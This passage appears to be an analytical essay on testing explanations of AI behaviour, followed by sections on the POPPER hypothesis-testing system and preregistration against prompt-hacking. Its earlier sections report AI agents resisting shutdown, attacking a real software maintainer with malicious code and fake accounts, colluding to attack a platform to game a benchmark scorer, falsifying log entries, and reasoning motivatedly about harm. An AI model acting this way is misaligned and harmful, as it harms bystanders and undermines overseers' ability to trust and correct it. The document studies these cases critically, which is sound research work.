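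Researchers who can change a model's activations can test an explanation more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of Claude's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already planned its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

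Adding a mouse-related direction might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and changed the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. This supports the claim that Claude's representation of the reward influenced its choice, but the researchers did not test the rest of the description.

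## Explaining why an AI agent misbehaved

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but some, notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with it and went on to the next problem. One possible explanation was that these models were trying to preserve themselves.

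Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected instead that the models interfered with the shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would keep the models from finishing, but didn't specify which took priority. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. Palisade replied with further experiments in which some models still interfered after an explicit instruction not to.

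The added statement was a fair test because the explanations predicted different results. A model confused by conflicting instructions should stop interfering once somebody resolves the conflict, while a model trying to preserve itself should continue. The result counts against self-preservation in the models that stopped, although a weak drive that gives way to a clear order would have produced the same result. Palisade's reply shows that ambiguity can't explain every case, but it doesn't establish self-preservation, since a model trained to finish tasks might also ignore an order that prevents this. Shutting a model down when it has no work left could separate these explanations, because only self-preservation predicts resistance then.

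### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), criticizes research on AI scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Enthusiasts for the ape research often recounted that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Washoe may have coined a name for swans, or may have signed for the water and then for the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated the teacher's.

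Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming, which relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and used words such as "pretend" that build a motive into the description of the behaviour.

Researchers who study scheming can argue that one well-documented run is enough to show that a model can do something, and that developers may have to act before anyone knows the cause. This is a good argument for claims about what models can do, but it doesn't support claims about why they do it, because a single run is usually consistent with several motives. Words for mental states seem harmless as long as the writer says what behaviour would show that they don't apply.

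### Replaying an attack on a real developer

A year later, AISI had to explain an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

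Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know how far the model believed the people were invented.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the belief by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing that summary. They replaced misleading words such as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, with another program simulating the outside world's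 responses so that nothing reached the internet. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 sincerely took the maintainer for part of the exercise | Attacks become rarer as the model learns that the maintainer is real | After about four clarifications it usually gave the right answers, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 |
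| It misunderstood what the exercise allowed | Attacks stop when the summary puts the maintainer out of scope | They stopped in 22 of 25 replays, but only after the summary also said "DO NOT ATTACK" |
| Its reasoning favours conclusions that let it carry on | Attacks continue, and mistakes about the maintainer favour attacking | Both happened |

The result in the first row is strong evidence that the agent wasn't simply mistaken about the facts. A sincere mistake should have disappeared once the agent had the correct facts, and the researchers tested this 16 times.

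The second row shows that directly prohibiting the attack reduced its rate from 100% to 12%, while information that the victim was real had made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three replays in which Mythos 5 attacked despite the prohibition. Three are too many, but the reduction deserves more attention than the report gives it. The summary also contradicted itself, because it put the maintainer out of scope but kept the model's own ranked list of next steps, with the attack still near the top. Mythos 5 may therefore have treated its old plan as an instruction. The researchers point out that limits on scope would normally come in the system prompt or the user's message. A replay that kept the clarifications but removed the old plan would show how much the plan contributed.

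The agent continued the attack even after one clarification that it would not lead to the flag. An agent pursuing only the flag should have stopped then, so this looks more like sticking to a plan than efficiently pursuing a goal.

Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack when given summaries that led them to say it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict remained clear in just three, all Claude models.

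### Honest error, inattention or motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly finds the model's approach acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. They base much of this conclusion on the reasons Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is little evidence either way.

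Other reasons were circular. In 17% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In about 1% of answers, it treated matching dates across independent websites as evidence of a very good simulation. Conflicting dates would presumably have counted as evidence of a poor simulation, so on this reasoning no evidence from the internet could have shown that it was real.

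All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers take both facts as signs of motivated reasoning. The comparison with weaker models makes a general lack of ability an unlikely cause. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and a model that wrongly concluded otherwise, for whatever reason, would have had to rely on bad arguments for that conclusion.

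A better test would change which mistake helps the model, much as Yang did with the second set of health records. A researcher could build an exercise in which the model may proceed only if a person is real. If Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, it should now make bad arguments that the person is real. If it habitually assumes that everything in an exercise is staged, it should make the same errors as before.

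The strongest evidence comes from how the model's answers changed over time. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. To check whether anything it had learned justified this change, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the results of its actions without its reasoning. Opus judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, were neutral in six and supported a link in one. A model that was weighing this evidence should have made those claims less often as the attack went on.

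The maintainer in each replay really was simulated, so Mythos 5's answer would have been reasonable if it had noticed that a program was inventing the responses. But it considered this possibility in only 9% of the replays, too few to be a likely explanation for the trend. The model may also have inferred from its own record of attacking that somebody must have permitted the attack. Showing it the same record as another agent's work would help to check this, because the inference would be equally plausible but the model would have no conduct of its own to defend.

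Inattention is another possibility. In the researchers' larger evaluation of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning never explicitly mentioned real-world harm in 60% of the runs in which it attacked. If the model did not consider the harm, it could not have been rationalising it, though reasoning text can omit what influenced a model. In those runs, a direct question may have made the model consider harm when the task had not. The changing answers suggest that inattention is not the whole explanation, but it could account for many of the attacks.

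### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis on 31 August, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed security failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic's October assessment of the AISI incident called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. That is a harsher description than motivated reasoning, because people usually call a false statement dishonest only if the speaker knows it is false. The replays show that Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked, but not whether it had that answer in mind when it acted.

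The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. They published separate analyses, but they shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to review the transcripts independently.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. In these cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A mistake about what was real explains Claude's behavior much better when the instructions encouraged that mistake. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these incidents. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged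 that incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### Inferring motives without a replay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the benchmark scored them, more than to steal answer keys.

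The order of events supports this. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check their logs and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have submitted the answers. The attack escalated about two days later. If they had wanted answers, they would have had little reason to attack anyone by then. The attribution would have been doubtful if the agents had submitted their answers as soon as they had them, or had searched the stolen data mainly for solutions.

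Interest in the attack fell after it revealed nothing useful about the scorer, as this explanation predicts. However, many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at about the same time for unknown reasons, so the fall is weak evidence for the explanation.

The agents probably had several motives. One influential agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems hosted the programs that the benchmark asked agents to break into. Others recognised that the attack was unethical but joined to help their peers, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. OpenAI's report, quoted in Reece (2026), emphasises that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If impossible tasks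 drove the agents to cheat, agents with solvable tasks should seldom have joined in, and a rerun with only solvable tasks should produce far less cheating.

Wijk and colleagues could not question the model or rerun it with one element changed, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the other 5% of the agents ran on.

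These assistants made errors that matter for judging motives. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive, and a second suggested that even this account might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. Another confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small tests of this technique. The order of events is firmer evidence than the agents' stated reasons, because it depends less on interpreting what the agents were thinking.

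### When "it knew it was a test" explains everything

People often explain a model's behaviour in an evaluation by saying that it knew it was being tested. If the model attacks someone, they say it thought the victim was fake, and if it refrains, they say it was behaving well for the test. An explanation that fits both outcomes is unfalsifiable, much like Adler's psychology, which could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who saves one.

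Järviniemi and colleagues avoid this by measuring two beliefs separately. Simulation awareness is the model's belief that its surroundings are not real, which should make attacks more common than in real use. Evaluation awareness, as they use the term, is the model's belief that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects its limits. This should make attacks rarer. If researchers have to say which belief a model held and show evidence of it, their explanation can be shown to be wrong.

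The replays tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it was aware of being in a simulation, and that explanation failed when clear information about the maintainer had no effect. The answer is less clear for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs in the larger evaluation, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison of replays. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

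The table shows how often each model in the larger evaluation tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
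| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but their reasons predict different behaviour. If practical obstacles stopped GPT-5.5, it should attack more often where an attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's context limit before the evaluation ended.

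The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected they were in an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models improved or only got better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which of these explains the change.

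Measuring the suspicion is difficult too. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test in 45%. The lower figure misses any suspicion the model did not write down, and the higher one may include suspicion created by the question. A model's statements about being in a simulation are also unreliable evidence of whether it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often simulation awareness appeared in the company's internal use of a model, where the work was real.

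Comparing runs in which the agent suspected a test with runs in which it didn't would help only if the scenarios were the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This suspicion was most common in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown, so comparing across scenarios would confuse the effect of suspicion with the effect of the scenario.

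A stronger test would keep the scenario the same but reduce Opus 5.5's suspicion that it is being tested, either by making the surroundings more realistic or by editing the model's activations. If Opus then began to attack, evaluation awareness would explain its earlier restraint. If it still refrained, that explanation would lose support, and anyone who claimed Opus had hidden its suspicion would need to propose another way to detect it.

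The idea that a capable model behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity is also hard to falsify. UK AISI acknowledges in an account of its sabotage tests that sophisticated models might act only when confident of success, and that its method could miss this. Stated that loosely, the idea fits every test that finds no sabotage. Researchers can make it testable by predicting that sabotage will become more common as the model's apparent chance of success rises, and then varying that chance.

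## Fixing the test before seeing the result

A prediction is more informative when the researcher can't adjust it after seeing the result. Human researchers usually have to promise not to look at the data first, but someone who runs an AI agent can withhold the data until the agent has chosen its test, as a system called POPPER does. A newer protocol for research that uses language models to label data requires the final run to use a model that nobody has released yet.

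*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of several language-model agents that tests hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (IL-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal). A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, together with a null hypothesis. This agent has access to the columns of the available tables and an example row, but not the rest of the data. Another model rates the proposal's relevance and can send it back. An execution agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values until the product reaches 1/α or the tests run out. The highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, was 0.1 in the main experiments, so the product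 had to reach 10.

### Evidence that permits early stopping

An e-value is a number calculated from data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the talk *POPPER*, Jin (2025) compares it to wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each test can expect to end with no more than £1, because the bets are fair at best. Ending with £10 would be evidence against the null hypothesis.

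POPPER uses the formula

e = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is

∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1.

The published examples fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. Under this strict conversion, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces the total. A single test reaches 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

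In return, the researcher can stop at any time. Suppose the product is 8 and the researcher is considering another test. If the null hypothesis is true, the next e-value averages at most 1, so the expected product is still at most 8. No stopping rule can therefore raise the average final product above 1. If the product reached 10 in more than a tenth of cases, stopping there would push the average above 1, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 10%. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) attributes this guarantee to Ville's inequality, which covers every point in the sequence at once. With ordinary significance tests, a researcher who runs up to five independent tests at the 10% level and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 41% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

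### Four tests of one gene

The table shows how POPPER tested the ZAP70 hypothesis. The e-values are calculated from the published p-values, except the one in brackets, which is inferred from the published products.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70's activity correlates with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
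| 3 | Whether genetic variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway | none, test failed | (0.5) | (1.33) |
| 4 | Whether rare variants in ZAP70 are associated with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The product passed 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER declared the hypothesis validated.

Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed test and moves on, and their pseudocode adds nothing to the evidence when a test fails. But if POPPER had left the failed test in round 3 out of the calculation, the final product would have been about 61.5. The published value is half that, 30.78, so POPPER must have treated the failure as a p-value of 1. In another published run, an execution agent that could not find its data reported a p-value of 1 as the "default".

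This is the safer rule. Suppose an agent reported a technical failure whenever its p-value came out above 0.25. If POPPER ignored those tests, the average e-value under the null hypothesis would be

√0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25,

which breaks the guarantee. Counting each failure as a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, so the agent can't gain by hiding bad results.

### Error rates, power and nine experts

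Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields and on hypotheses about which genes regulate either of two immune signals, IL-2 and interferon-gamma. Earlier experiments that switched genes on or off in human immune cells had identified the genes that regulate each signal. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled columns of the data to destroy the relationships in it. The table shows results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Power is the share of true hypotheses that a method validated.

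| Method | False positives: published research | False positives: IL-2 | False positives: interferon | Power: published research | Power: IL-2 | Power: interferon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
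| A single coding agent | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 1% | 2% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes that they are independent and that the decision to stop testing didn't depend on the results. POPPER kept its false positive rate close to the 10% target and still found more than half of the true hypotheses.

However, the result depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives rose to 23% on published research and 78% on IL-2, although the formula and threshold were the same. The mathematical guarantee applies only when the agents choose suitable tests and calculate valid p-values.

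Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists, each of whom tested two IL-2 hypotheses. Two of the biologists described themselves as beginners in genetic data analysis, and two as beginners in hypothesis testing. Both the experts and POPPER validated six of the nine true hypotheses. One side made one false positive in nine and the other made two. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The evidence for equal accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for the gain in speed. With only nine true hypotheses, the 95% interval for a success rate of six in nine runs from about 30% to 93%, so the study could have missed a large difference in accuracy.

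### Whether the implication follows

POPPER's guarantee requires that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is also true. If ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, for example, there must be no correlation between ZAP70 and the IL-2 pathway. This condition rarely holds in biology, because two genes can be correlated when they are active in the same cells, even if neither regulates the other.

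In one published run, the agent was testing whether the gene LCP2 regulates IL-2, and after three rounds the product was only 0.41. It then tested whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere and got a p-value of 0.00008. This raised the product to 22.7, and POPPER validated the hypothesis. But a gene can be active in immune tissue for many reasons. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test because the gene "could still be highly expressed in immune tissues for other functions". POPPER's conclusion about LCP2 was correct, but the immune-tissue test could not justify it.

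The relevance check does not reliably prevent this. Its instructions cover the strength of the evidence, the connection to a mechanism and the predictive value, but not whether one null hypothesis follows from the other. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposals on the same scale and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the model. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.55, which shows moderate agreement about relevance but does not show that the implications hold.

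The error rates in the table barely measure this weakness, because shuffling the data would also remove LCP2's link with immune tissue, and POPPER would then correctly find nothing. False positives rose without the relevance check, so shuffled data can expose some bad tests, but not those that misinterpret a real association. A better control would keep the original data and test genes that the laboratory experiments found to have no effect on IL-2.

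A single bad test can also outweigh everything else, because an e-value has no upper limit. For RAB39A, the agent planned to test whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affect the activity of RAB39A in one type of white blood cell. That test gave a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ and an e-value of about 940,000, so POPPER validated a false hypothesis.

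Huang and colleagues examined 128 failed runs, using OpenAI's o1 for most of the classification. The most common fault, in 36% of them, was misinterpreting a p-value. Another 28% had ineffective tests, and 17% had tests that the hypothesis did not imply. They found no p-hacking and only one hallucination. Agents can also misdescribe their results in a successful run. In its summary of the LCP2 run, the agent reported a "strong correlation" and "significant physical interactions" from two tests with p-values of 1.0.

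### Whether each test brings new evidence

The guarantee also assumes that the choice of test does not depend on the data it will use. Withholding the tables from the design agent helps, but the execution agent sees them. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent ranked 54 tissues by the gene's activity before deciding which three to count as immune. Blood, spleen and an immune cell line were the obvious choices, so this probably did little harm, but the ranking could have influenced a less obvious grouping.

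Prior knowledge is harder to exclude. Huang and colleagues formally assume that the agents' training was independent of the data. This is doubtful for famous public collections of genetic data, because a model may have been trained on papers that report a gene's associations in them. It could then propose a test that is likely to succeed based on those papers. Running the agents on shuffled data wouldn't reveal this, because the published associations no longer hold after shuffling.

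Jin adds that the agents must not reuse data. Yet in a run on the gene GRAP2, POPPER validated the hypothesis with four tests that all used the same table of gene activity.

| Test of GRAP2 and IL-2 across tissues | p-value | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between their activity | 0.031 | 2.84 |
| Whether both are present or absent together | 0.183 | 3.32 |
| Correlation after adjusting for a third gene | 0.028 | 9.91 |
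| Correlation compared with that of random genes | 0.056 | 20.94 |

Three of these tests examine almost the same correlation, so multiplying their e-values counts much of the evidence more than once. An agent that repeated the first test would have gotten a product above 10 on the third attempt.

POPPER's strict conversion of p-values to e-values limits false positives from repeated tests when an agent can run only a few. Repeating one test five times brings the combined e-value to 10 only if the test's p-value is below 0.0995, which happens about 10% of the time under the null hypothesis. Ten repetitions would produce false positives almost 16% of the time, and unlimited repetitions 25%. Tests that overlap only partly could behave differently, so capping the number of tests does not remove the need for new data.

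### What a rejection supports

Karl Popper wanted scientists to make predictions that could refute their own theory, but POPPER tries to refute the opposite claim, that there is no relation. A test that finds nothing lowers the product but never counts as refuting the hypothesis, and later tests can outweigh it. For example, ZAP70's protein showed no sign of binding to the IL-2 pathway, and the hypothesis still passed. The registry proposed by Takahara and Mizoguchi is closer to Popper's idea in this respect, because its agent can mark a hypothesis as refuted.

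The predictions are also often vague. For GRAP2, the design agent would have accepted either a positive or a negative correlation as support. Rejecting "no correlation" therefore supports every explanation that predicts a correlation, including the rival one that both genes are active in the same immune cells. Switching off GRAP2 in those cells and measuring IL-2 would distinguish the two, because only the hypothesis that GRAP2 regulates IL-2 predicts a change. POPPER could use the results if somebody ran this experiment, but the published version has only existing data.

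Jin says that the system borrows Popper's view of testing and not necessarily his wider view of what counts as science. That is a reasonable aim for a filter. Language models can propose thousands of hypotheses, and it is useful to discard those that show no association with anything relevant. But POPPER's word "validated" claims too much. If one proposed hypothesis in ten were true, the IL-2 error rate and power would imply that only

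(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.082) ≈ 44%

of the validated hypotheses were true. Huang and colleagues warn about this themselves and suggest a further procedure that uses the e-values to limit the share of false discoveries. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* makes the broader objection that a significant result on one dataset is not verification, however fluent the explanation that comes with it.

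### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

POPPER's agents analyse measurements, but researchers also use language models to produce them. A model might label thousands of documents, and the researcher then tests a hypothesis on the labels. Changing the prompt, the randomness of the output or the answer format can change the labels, which gives researchers another way to p-hack.

Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this. A psychologist who preregisters an experiment usually can't know what future participants will do. Someone who uses an existing model can try dozens of prompts in private, choose the one that works, preregister it already knowing the result, and then present the rerun as the first test.

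A protocol published in June 2026 closes this loophole by using a model that did not exist when the researcher made the commitment:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as many attempts as necessary.
2. Preregister the final version, together with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the preregistered analysis on that model and report the result.

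Its designers tested it on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. None should have been labelled AI-written, since the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in half of the pairs. The designers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

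They then checked whether each hack would also have worked on the next model. The hack failed there in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). The designers had also preregistered their own experiment. Seven hacks worked on GPT-5.4, the last eligible model before their commitment. The first eligible model after the commitment was Grok 4.20.

| Task and settings | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
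|---|---|---|
| Reviews, leading prompt with rules for unclear cases | 4% | 2% |
| Diaries, plain prompt | 56% | 48% |
| Diaries, low randomness | 55% | 50% |
| Diaries, high randomness | 54% | 57.9% |
| Diaries in batches of ten | 55% | 50% |
| Diaries in batches, low randomness | 53% | 52% |
| Diaries in batches, high randomness | 55% | 46.5% |

Six of the seven hacks failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results, but all seven come from the same pair of models and most use the same diaries, so they are far from independent.

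### How much protection the protocol gives

The threshold for the diaries is very low. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each of the 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A conventional 5% significance test would require 59. Only two of the 184 usable diary results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of these hacks are small fluctuations that are not statistically significant. The designers report that the protocol also works well at other thresholds, except very small ones, but higher thresholds leave fewer hacks to test it on.

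Across all the diary results, 24% reached the threshold. If a result on one model were unrelated to the result on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, which is close to the 72.7% that did fail. Testing on a new model worked much like testing on a new sample. The 27% of hacks that carried over is also near the 31% that the threshold would allow by chance. By comparison, a researcher free to choose among the 11 combinations could find a hack on 15 of the 18 models with usable diary results.

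For the reviews, hacks carried over from one model to the next more often than they would have if the results were unrelated. Only 12% of results reached the threshold, so about 88% of hacks should have failed if the models had nothing in common, but only 74% did. Four of the six surviving hacks used batches of ten reviews. They carried over from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.6 and from there to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called 11% to 13% of the reviews AI-written when it received them in batches. Another carried over between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released two days apart. Models can share a weakness, and waiting for a new model won't rule out a hack that exploits it.

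The surviving diary hacks also came mostly from two of the 11 combinations. Five of eight hacks carried over when the prompt included worked examples, and five of seven did with the plain prompt at low randomness, compared with two of 29 for the other nine combinations. Searching 11 combinations after the fact is likely to turn up some pattern, so these two need testing on later models. The pattern for worked examples is more plausible, because an example can push different models in the same direction.

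A dishonest researcher might look for such patterns too. The designers simulated one who preregisters the strongest current hack and another who preregisters the combination that has worked most often. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks, and at least half when they considered each company's models separately. They also altered the diary sample so that the second day really had fewer calories more often. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat run on the same model, so the protocol did not seem to miss more real effects.

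Someone who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Waiting without a commitment would achieve much less, because four of the six models released after the designers' preregistration could still be hacked with at least one combination.

### What a preregistered plan leaves open

A researcher could secretly preregister all 11 combinations and publish only the one that succeeds. The protocol's designers reply that registries can flag near-duplicate plans or make every plan public after a delay. Making every plan public is more useful because readers can then count the plans that led to no paper.

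The protocol also fixes only the choices about the model. If the researcher picked the documents because they gave a good result, the protocol doesn't correct for that, because the next model will label the same documents. A coding agent that selects among analyses of existing data poses a different problem, and replaying the agent suits it better.

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it leaves researchers' incentives unchanged. They still gain more from a surprising result than from a null one, and will look for whatever freedom the plan leaves them. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) argues that language models are unsuitable for most data analysis because they are biased, variable and easy to manipulate. That seems too sweeping, because with the plain prompt and default settings, no model in the review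 task classified more than 2% of the human reviews as AI-written. However, this result does not show how well the models would recognise AI-written reviews.

Besides a date, a plan for AI research should include the prompts, model versions, settings, exclusions and number of runs, and state which result would count against the hypothesis. Claude Code could reach the verdict it had been told to favour partly because many of its plans had no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis. The colleague who explained the chess-trained model's scores by "reorganisation" could preregister that explanation in full, and still no result would count against it. Yang and Shi had preregistered their measure of surprise, but it turned out to be faulty, and a trial run on data with a known answer might have revealed this earlier.
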